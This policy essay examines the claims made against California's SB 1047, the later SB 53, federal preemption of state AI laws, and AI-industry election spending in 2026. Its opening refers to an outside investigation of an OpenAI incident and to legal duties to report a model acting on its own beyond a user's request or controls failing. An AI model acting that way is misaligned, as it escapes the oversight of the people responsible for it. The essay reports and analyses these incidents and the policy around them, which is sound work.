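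OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation covered the period from 26 June, which left out the May warnings, and the investigators weren't asked to judge OpenAI's response or its repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing important. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it made some decisions about the draft partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR disclosed all of this and considers the access a good precedent, but the next company could offer worse terms or refuse altogether.

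A legal duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic chose to search 141,006 test runs, but another company might decide not to if every discovery brought a fine. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty. An AI law could likewise treat prompt reports leniently and reserve heavy fines for companies that ignore alarms or hide what they find.

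## The claims made against California's SB 1047, checked against its text

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to requiring such reports than the laws that followed it. It would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general that a model had acted on its own beyond a user's request, or that important controls had failed, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under the bill, OpenAI could have disputed in May 2026 whether the risk had demonstrably increased, but it couldn't have justified not reporting by saying that the model was unreleased or that nobody was hurt.

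Opponents of SB 1047 told founders that they could go to jail, that the bill covered startups, that it would end open-weight AI and that companies would leave the state. Some of these claims were false from the start, others were true only of an early draft, and a few were still true when the bill reached the governor.

### How the bill changed

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, as Fortune (2024) reported. Three documents show how the bill changed: the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyses the March version; a June analysis by the California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee; and the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

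| Provision | March | June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; also fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
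| Statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, without perjury |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The same, under a new board | An existing agency and the board |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Accredited auditor's certificate from 2028 | Every year from 2026 |

The final bill would also have required developers to protect their models from theft, to be able to shut them down, and to let employees report dangers to the state. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill provided for a public cluster called CalCompute, partly for startups, but only if the legislature later funded it.

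Until June, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying before training that its model would have no dangerous capabilities. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which Thierer posted, said this "limited duty exemption" forced developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because a company can't test a model that it hasn't trained. Both exaggerated, since the exemption was optional and required reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and a developer without it could still train a model after adopting safeguards. But it was strange to ask for certification before training, and the committee's analysts agreed that developers would be assessing a model "before it exists". The committee removed the exemption.

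Legislators also removed a rule that Cerf might have liked. In the March and June versions, a developer selling access to a covered model had to publish a uniform price list and could not discriminate unlawfully between customers. That would have given startups some protection against the companies whose models they rent. According to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener dropped it after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. (Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.)

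### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

The Y Combinator founders wrote in June that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill at the time required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms the model might reasonably cause and how likely it was that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

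On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. An officer who sincerely but mistakenly believes that a model is safe has not committed perjury, though one who hides an alarming test result might have.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August and conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about deliberate conduct. The firm still worried that an officer would have to decide which of many unlikely disasters to list, and might face prosecution for leaving one out. It added that lawyers would therefore tell companies to list everything, which would make the statements less useful. This second point is sensible, since risk warnings in share prospectuses have the same problem.

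The founders' claim was still false. NVCA's claim in its letter of 6 August was closer to the truth. It warned of imprisonment for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" but didn't mention that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate. NVCA also quoted the "reasonably exclude" standard from the March version, which legislators had replaced by June. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and left only the existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

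### Whether the bill covered startups

Wiener answered this claim by saying that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He was right about models trained from scratch. He also said that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, and the Assembly analysts estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, and that several companies in its own portfolio had raised more than that. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to the money a company had raised. A startup that raised $150 million and spent $40 million on each of three models would stay well below the threshold. A startup that spent over $100 million on a single frontier model would be covered, and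 Wiener was wrong to imply that no such company could be called a startup.

The firm made a better point about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The June version set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations but no minimum cost. At about $139 million for 10^26 operations, reaching that threshold would have cost about $42 million, so the rule would not have covered any garage startup in 2024. If computing became ten times cheaper, though, the same work would cost about $4 million. The regulator could also have lowered the threshold from 2027, with no minimum cost to limit which developers the rule covered. The August amendments addressed this complaint by adding a $10 million minimum that no agency could change.

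Two of the firm's other arguments misread the bill. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and there were none. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the bill had no threshold for "covered model derivatives". But the duties fell on the "developer", meaning whoever did the original training or the expensive fine-tuning. Legislators included derivatives so that a developer couldn't escape its duties by copying its own model onto another machine.

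A startup could still have suffered indirectly. The June version let a court order a developer to shut down or delete a model, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that businesses relying on that model might suddenly lose access. Wiener reduced this risk in August by removing the explicit references to shutdown and deletion, but a court could still have issued an injunction.

### Whether it would have banned open-weight models

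According to Wiener's letter, Y Combinator argued that the shutdown and testing duties "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Nobody can shut down a model that other people have downloaded, so a duty to do so would have amounted to such a ban.

Wiener replied that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The text was not quite that clear. The June definition of a full shutdown limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit, as Andreessen Horowitz noticed. The final text added the limit, so the item reads "a covered model controlled by a developer". The firm also feared that a shutdown mechanism would give hackers a way in, as a backdoor in encryption does. The Assembly analysts had already explained that a developer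 could put the mechanism in the hardware running the model rather than in the model itself.

The harder problem was liability for what other people do to a published model. The final bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases also covered risks from a model's derivatives, and it required developers to test for the effects of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can count those safeguards in its favour, but one that publishes the weights has to assume that somebody will remove them.

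Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little data. The committee's analysts cited OpenAI's statement that behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). They compared this with a leaked estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible until another party's fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the original training compute. The analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over that range.

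The August amendments narrowed this liability. A developer would be responsible only if its model had materially helped to cause the harm, and not if the culprit could have caused it as easily without the model. The bill also excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But legislators may have made a mistake when they added the $10 million minimum. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy stripped of its safeguards for $500 would not count. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, on the ground that its own model had enabled the harm.

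SB 1047 would not have banned open-weight models. The R Street coalition admitted that it would ban no existing ones but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of those near the frontier. That would have happened if frontier models became dangerous once their safeguards were removed, and the bill was meant to stop the publication of such models. If they stayed harmless, developers could have kept publishing them, though cautious legal departments might still have refused. Mozilla (2024) published a letter asking legislators to assign responsibility in a "tailored and proportionate" way, which describes what was at stake more fairly than "ban" does.

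This mattered to small companies that had no duties under the bill. House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to the Assembly's speaker, which argued that openness promotes competition by giving small firms access to markets. This is the strongest form of the Little Tech case against SB 1047, and it doesn't depend on the claim that the bill regulated those firms.

### Whether companies could escape by leaving

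The founders also wrote that companies outside California would be "free from this burden as written", and that this would give developers a large incentive to move. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the text contained no such requirement.

The firm was right about the wording. SB 1047 defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, without specifying where, and the amendments never addressed this. But the omission also undermines the founders' claim, since the definition doesn't exempt a company in Texas.

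Andreessen Horowitz relied instead on the general presumption that a state's laws apply only within its territory, and also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but these two points are hard to combine, because if companies could escape the bill by moving to Texas, it would put little burden on companies there. A court would probably have looked for some connection to California, such as customers there, which would have made Wiener's description roughly correct.

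Moving out of California would have been a poor financial choice even if it had exempted a laboratory from the bill. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 employees spends $50,000 to relocate each of them, or $50 million in total. If compliance costs $4 million a year, the laboratory needs twelve and a half years to recover the expense, assuming every employee agrees to move. NVCA worried that the state would lose tax revenue if even a few AI startups left, but the bill required nothing of nearly all those startups, which might have left because someone wrongly told them it did.

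Both sides cited California's record selectively. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the state ranked ninth in new technology businesses in 2023, and that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas. The article it cited on Hewlett Packard Enterprise attributed the move to cutting costs and recruiting talent. Wiener wrote that predictions of an exodus never come true, citing the state's privacy law and San Francisco's recovery after people had declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. But companies do leave, and a city's growth doesn't show how much faster it would have grown under different laws.

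Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from the Bay Area, pointed out in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that Meta had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of European rules. Meta withheld a product rather than moving its offices, but its decision still suggests a real danger for startups, which could have lost access to a model that competitors elsewhere were using. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, said that a developer could avoid the bill only by doing no business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. That makes withdrawal from the state unlikely, though Meta was willing to withhold a product from the whole European Union.

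### Whether the threshold was arbitrary

Wiener treated this objection more respectfully than the others. He conceded that computing power might not track the risks of future models, but defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown to be safe enough. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number. SB 1047 would have let the regulator update its threshold from 2027.

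Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill put no limits on this power, but the bill required the regulator to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and didn't let it change the $100 million minimum for full training runs.

The opponents also contradicted one another about the effect of falling computing prices. Andreessen Horowitz thought the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. The R Street coalition thought a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. The coalition was right about full training runs, because a model had to exceed both the computing and cost thresholds. If computing prices fell by 20 percent, a $110 million run would cost $88 million and no longer qualify. Developers of two equally capable models could then have different legal duties because they trained them at different times.

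The threshold was arbitrary in the way a speed limit is, and it was flawed because it left out models that cost less but performed as well as those it covered. But this flaw exempted companies from the bill, so it doesn't support the objection that the bill regulated too much. The March version partly avoided the problem by also covering models with similar performance, whatever they cost. Wiener replaced that provision with a dollar minimum, which he told Y Combinator and a16z was meant to avoid covering startups unintentionally.

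### Vague duties and new liability

The founders claimed that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm. The bill's definition of artificial intelligence was broad, but its computing and cost thresholds excluded ordinary software.

The duties SB 1047 placed on developers were vague. If a test suggested that a model raised a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 percent to 3 percent, nothing in the bill would settle whether that was an "unreasonable risk". Andreessen Horowitz complained that the June version defined its standard, "reasonable assurance", only by saying that it did not mean certainty, and that there was no agreed way to measure AI safety. The August version replaced it with "reasonable care", which courts have long used in negligence cases, and required courts to consider how a developer's precautions compared with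 those of its competitors. That is clearer, but the first company taken to court would still have borne the legal costs of establishing what the standard required.

Wiener replied to Lofgren that a legislature which waits for complete standards will never act. He could point to draft federal guidance and to commitments the large laboratories had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. His reply is a fair answer to a demand for certainty, but it gives a company little help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

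He was less accurate about liability. His July letter told founders that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Under the June version, the attorney general could also sue over an imminent threat to public safety. Under the final text, a violation that caused one injury or some property damage could bring a penalty of up to $10 million on a $100 million training run, and up to $30 million for a later violation. Andreessen Horowitz was right that this liability was new, although developers could already be sued for negligence.

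By August, the bill had also addressed the firm's complaint that competitors could obtain confidential safety reports through public records requests. The final version exempted the protocols and audit reports from those requests and let companies redact trade secrets from the published copies.

### The opposition from large companies

Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) quotes Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, calling the founders' letter "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California". According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Y Combinator and a16z portrayed the bill as an attempt by market leaders to keep out competitors.

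The market leaders didn't act as if SB 1047 favoured them. Transformer found no Big Tech company that publicly supported it. Google opposed it unless amended, IBM opposed it outright and Meta had "concerns". Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did, though a member may not share its trade group's position. In August, OpenAI opposed the bill directly. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from Wiener's office, lists supporters from national security, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre.

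Anthropic was the partial exception. After the August amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports.

Google and OpenAI probably opposed SB 1047 because it would have regulated them. A large company can publicly oppose a law and still gain from it if smaller rivals suffer more, which would fit the regulatory capture argument. But SB 1047 put its duties on the large companies and exempted nearly all their smaller rivals, and its sponsors were advocacy groups, not AI companies.

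The investors still opposed the bill after it was amended. On 12 September, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom to veto it, although Wiener had already removed the perjury penalty and protected small-scale fine-tuning. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) compared the bill to European rules and predicted stagnation. An opponent of all advance regulation could reasonably have kept opposing the bill, but the claims about founders going to prison no longer had any basis in the amended text.

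### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He said smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", as quoted by Courthouse News.

Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small companies was nearly the reverse of the Little Tech argument, made by Y Combinator and a16z, that it would burden them. A law that followed his reasoning might cover a twelve-person company with a model that designs proteins, a company SB 1047 would not have covered. He also agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a disaster before acting. According to Legal Dive, he thought a California-only approach might be warranted, since 32 of the 50 largest AI companies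 were based there.

Another of Newsom's objections was closer to a16z's. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes him as saying that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Judging a system by where it is deployed makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, but less sense for a general-purpose model, because the same model can draft one customer's emails and answer another's questions about pathogens. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that if a developer builds such a system unsafely, nobody can enforce rules about what people do with it.

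Newsom was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger. That is a reason to add dangerous small models to the bill, but it doesn't justify leaving the developers of large models without duties in the meantime.

### SB 53 and the test of the relocation claim

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that several academics would review the risks of leading models. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose startup, World Labs, had a16z as an investor. The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks on companies' claims.

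Wiener built SB 53 around much of this. He kept SB 1047's published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown duty and annual audit. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it. Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still opposed it. After the signing, McCune of a16z acknowledged that the law took some account of startups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI.

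a16z opposed both the bill with a release ban and the one without. This is consistent with its general view that states should not regulate AI development. It also suggests that the drafting errors in SB 1047 did not decide the firm's position.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is only a weak test of the prediction that AI companies would leave California, because it requires so little. If no laboratory leaves over a duty to publish a document, that doesn't show that none would have left over SB 1047's audits and possible ban on releasing a model. It would be more informative if many did leave, since that would mean even light rules can drive companies away.

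Total investment is a poor measure of whether SB 53 drives AI companies out of California. A few enormous funding rounds for San Francisco laboratories can raise the state's total while smaller companies move elsewhere, and a national boom can hide California's losses to other states. A better comparison would track new AI companies, research jobs and headquarters in California and in states without a similar law, before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It would also separate the developers the law covers from the startups it exempts. If both groups left at the same rate, the cause would probably be something else, such as rents or taxes.

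Taxes make it particularly hard to attribute founders' departures from California to AI safety law. A proposed ballot measure would impose a one-time tax on billionaires who were living in the state on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. A billionaire founder who moved to Texas or Florida that winter had a much larger financial reason to leave than the cost of publishing a safety framework.

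## Federal preemption and election spending, 2025 to 2026

While Wiener was working on SB 53 in 2025, opponents of state AI laws were asking Congress to preempt them. Preemption would spare these opponents from fighting similar bills in California, New York and Illinois. One public reason they gave was that startups suffer most when every state writes its own rules. This argument is stronger than most of those made against SB 1047.

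### Why a patchwork hurts small firms most

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who fears "a patchwork that could disrupt innovation" when American companies most need to compete. A company has to read each new law, adjust its product and file the paperwork. The total work depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are.

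Suppose a startup that sells hiring software has $2 million in revenue and spends $100,000 to comply with the first state's law. If nine more states copy that law, each may add only $5,000 in filing costs, for a total of $145,000, or about 7 percent of revenue. If each instead writes its own definitions and requires its own audit, at $80,000 per state, the total is $820,000, or 41 percent. A competitor with $10 billion in revenue would pay less than 0.01 percent in either case.

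The argument is therefore strong when applied to laws on hiring tools, which cover small companies and differ from one another, but weak for the frontier laws, which apply to almost no startups and are much alike in New York and Illinois.

Bill counts overstate the patchwork of state AI laws. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 but enacted only 131, according to a CCIA count reported by Broadband Breakfast. State AI bills deal with deepfakes, workplace surveillance, data privacy and much else, so hardly any company would have to comply with all 131.

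CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from companies adopting AI faster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. It also measures gains to the Treasury, so it is little help in judging what a startup spends on compliance.

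### The objection that preemption would leave no rule

Preemption removes state rules even if Congress has not written any to replace them. Common Dreams quoted Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, as saying that a White House proposal in March 2026 "would effectively mean no US regulation of AI at all", apart from rules on intimate deepfakes. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued that states must keep their powers until federal law ensures that companies develop and use AI responsibly.

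Weissman exaggerates, because federal laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection apply to AI companies regardless of what happens to state law. But he is right about the duties in the frontier laws, which have no federal equivalent.

AI companies want preemption, and some might accept federal audits and incident reports to get it. They would have much less reason to accept any conditions if Congress gave them preemption first. Supporters of quick action reasonably reply that each new state law creates officials and advocates who will defend it. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, said "the longer you wait, the harder it gets".

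### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, offered nothing in exchange. The Senate removed it from the budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The vote suggests that almost no senator wanted to be on record defending a decade without state rules. It doesn't show that 99 senators opposed preemption in every form, because a margin like that usually means that supporters had given up before the vote.

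President Trump publicly endorsed preemption that November, and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Its opening section makes the Little Tech argument that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump also presented the order as a way to keep pace with China.

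An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, and a law could count as onerous even if it covered no startups.

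The opposition came from both parties. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that "an executive order can’t block states", and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected to federal preemption. By June 2026, Broadband Breakfast was describing the administration's effort as stalled in the courts.

Federal pressure may have had an effect in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act covered high-risk uses such as hiring, so it was closer to the laws that startups face. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements. Colorado's legislators may have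 had other reasons to soften the law, but a small state might well prefer rewriting a statute to defending it against the federal government.

In July the Federal Trade Commission said in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides parts of state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

### The White House framework

The administration sent Congress its own proposal on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

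This argument differs from the one about startups because it would apply just as well if OpenAI and Google were the only AI companies in the country. The framework also objected to state laws that conflict with a national strategy for "global AI dominance", which is again the argument about China.

Two other parts would help small companies more. One would stop states from punishing developers for what third parties do illegally with their models, which matters a lot to anyone who publishes open weights. The other would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for things that are legal without it. A startup could use this second part to challenge a special audit for hiring software, since a company may legally screen applicants by hand. But a rejected applicant could answer that the audit exists because software can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

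### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made the first serious offer to exchange a freeze on state laws for federal duties on AI companies. Their 269-page discussion draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, required audits, and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The freeze and the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them. This would have partly solved the bargaining problem, because the companies couldn't have kept the freeze after the duties lapsed.

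The sponsors then split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July.

The bill's Republican sponsors appealed to both innovation and company size. Obernolte said that rules must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Little Tech premise can therefore support a bill with advance duties, as long as they fall on the handful of companies at the frontier.

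Trahan's office lists California's AB 2013 among the state laws that the wider package would displace. That law requires training-data summaries and has no exemption for small companies, so preempting it would give startups real relief. But the draft would leave states free to regulate how people use AI, and those laws account for most of the burden on small firms. The FRONTIER Act would help them even less, since it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and its exceptions preserve state rules for companies that deploy AI. On the whole, these bills would leave in place the differing state rules that many startups face, because they mainly preempt laws that affect few of them.

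Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December. After the midterms, Trahan circulated an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If it passed, California could keep a stronger law than Texas, so the industry would face a national minimum plus stricter rules that vary by state. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but Trump can veto whatever they pass.

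### Who paid for the campaign

a16z and its allies launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Its stated purpose was to elect people who want one national approach to AI. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* quotes one of its strategists, Zac Moffatt, on supporting "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework". The same article describes these candidates as opponents of a patchwork of state rules.

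Its donors include Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The money therefore came mostly from investors and an executive of one of the largest AI laboratories, not from founders with five employees. This doesn't refute the argument about startups.

The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which urged Congress to adopt the March framework. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, was at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed preemption, though the visit alone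 doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $133 million with its affiliates in 2024. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties, attacked a few prominent critics, and campaigned on whatever issues local voters cared about. Doug Calidas of ARI, the advocacy group that wants federal safety standards, said politicians were "scared they’re going to replicate that model". Such a campaign can succeed without winning many races if legislators drop a bill for fear of an attack.

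Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started the opposing network, Public First, in response. Carson is also president of ARI. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026. By September, Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million.

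*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its own money must not go to elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group with $40 million it can't spend on elections and $40 million it can could use the first sum for research and lobbying and all of the second for campaigns.

Both networks' money is hard to trace. Public First Action can keep its donors anonymous. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

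### Why the totals conflict

Reports give very different totals for this money, mostly because the totals cover different things. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives the largest. Two others come from post-election reports, one by NDTV Profit and one by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
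| Over $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to groups on both sides | Campaign Legal Center |
| $125 million | Money raised by Leading the Future | Scripps News |
| $116 million | Political giving by Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly to Republicans | Miller and colleagues |
| At least $54 million | Spending by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Spending by Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
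| $50.7 million | Spending by both networks in the primaries, from election filings | Sledge |

The $180 million figure is the easiest to misuse. Much of it came from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president, who funded opposing sides, but Campaign Legal Center treats it as one industry's effort to get the policies it wants. The $116 million is political spending by two men, who are also among Fairshake's largest donors, and it covers more than AI.

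Reports differed on how much money Leading the Future had raised. In February, Pigman (2026) wrote in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that filings showed the group had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The Los Angeles Times reported in the same week that donors had given $50 million and that the group planned to spend $125 million. Fox News reported that the group had more than $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026. The group had hardly begun to advertise, so it should have had more left if it had received $125 million. That figure probably included pledges.

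The spending figures are more consistent than they appear. Public First spent about $15 million of the $50.7 million in primary money on one candidate, Alex Bores, which leaves at most about $36 million for Leading the Future. Adding the $7.4 million that Leading the Future had spent on the general election by 26 October brings that maximum to about $43 million, $11 million less than its reported total. Advertising in the last week of the campaign would explain part of that gap, as would the more than $2 million it spent on the Florida governor's race, which is not a federal election. Public First's $63 million is harder to check and presumably includes advertising by its nonprofit.

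### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act as a member of the State Assembly, and in 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first major target. Its Democratic arm had spent $1.1 million against him by February and more than $8 million by the end of the race.

The advertisements mostly avoided AI. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with the federal immigration agency, and accused him of hypocrisy. Bores said he had left the company because of that work. He also pointed out that Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and supports Trump's border policy, was helping to pay for the attacks.

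Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, even though Public First spent $15 million for him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. The amount of AI money therefore did not decide the race, though some people took his loss as proof that such money could end a career.

A defender of the money theory could argue that attacks work better than praise, or that the attacks came first and set his reputation. Either could be true, and one race isn't enough evidence to tell. The result is even weaker evidence of what Manhattan voters thought of AI regulation, since the main attack on him was that he had helped Trump's immigration agency.

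The primary changed the behaviour of donors and politicians. It accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million in primary spending, according to Sledge's analysis of the filings (the campaigns' rounded figures add up to slightly more). It also made Leading the Future well known, which is a disadvantage because the group's method is to talk about issues other than AI.

### The November results

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, and two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the count. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won.

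These numbers mostly reflect which races each group entered. If a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95 percent chance of winning, and 8 in close races, each with a 35 percent chance, it should expect about 41 winners even if its money changes no votes. Leading the Future favoured safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

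The party a group supported also mattered, because 2026 was a Democratic landslide. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* shows that the main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent $345 million on the general election, with 3 percent of it backing winners. Its Democratic equivalent spent $281.5 million, all of it backing winners. Differences in the strategists' skill do not explain a gap that large. In the same data, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69 percent, but donors also tend to favor candidates who are likely to win.

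Primaries in safe seats are a better place to look for influence, because the nominee usually wins the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a crowded Democratic primary in Illinois, where money could have mattered. But this strategy can fail, as it did when the group supported Aaron Flint in the primary for a Montana district that Fox News then described as reliably Republican, and he lost in November.

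The network's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Reports of the network's spending on her range from over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest figure, from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, covers only American Mission. The $4.8 million figure, from Miller and colleagues, covers spending by a closely linked new super PAC through two of its arms.

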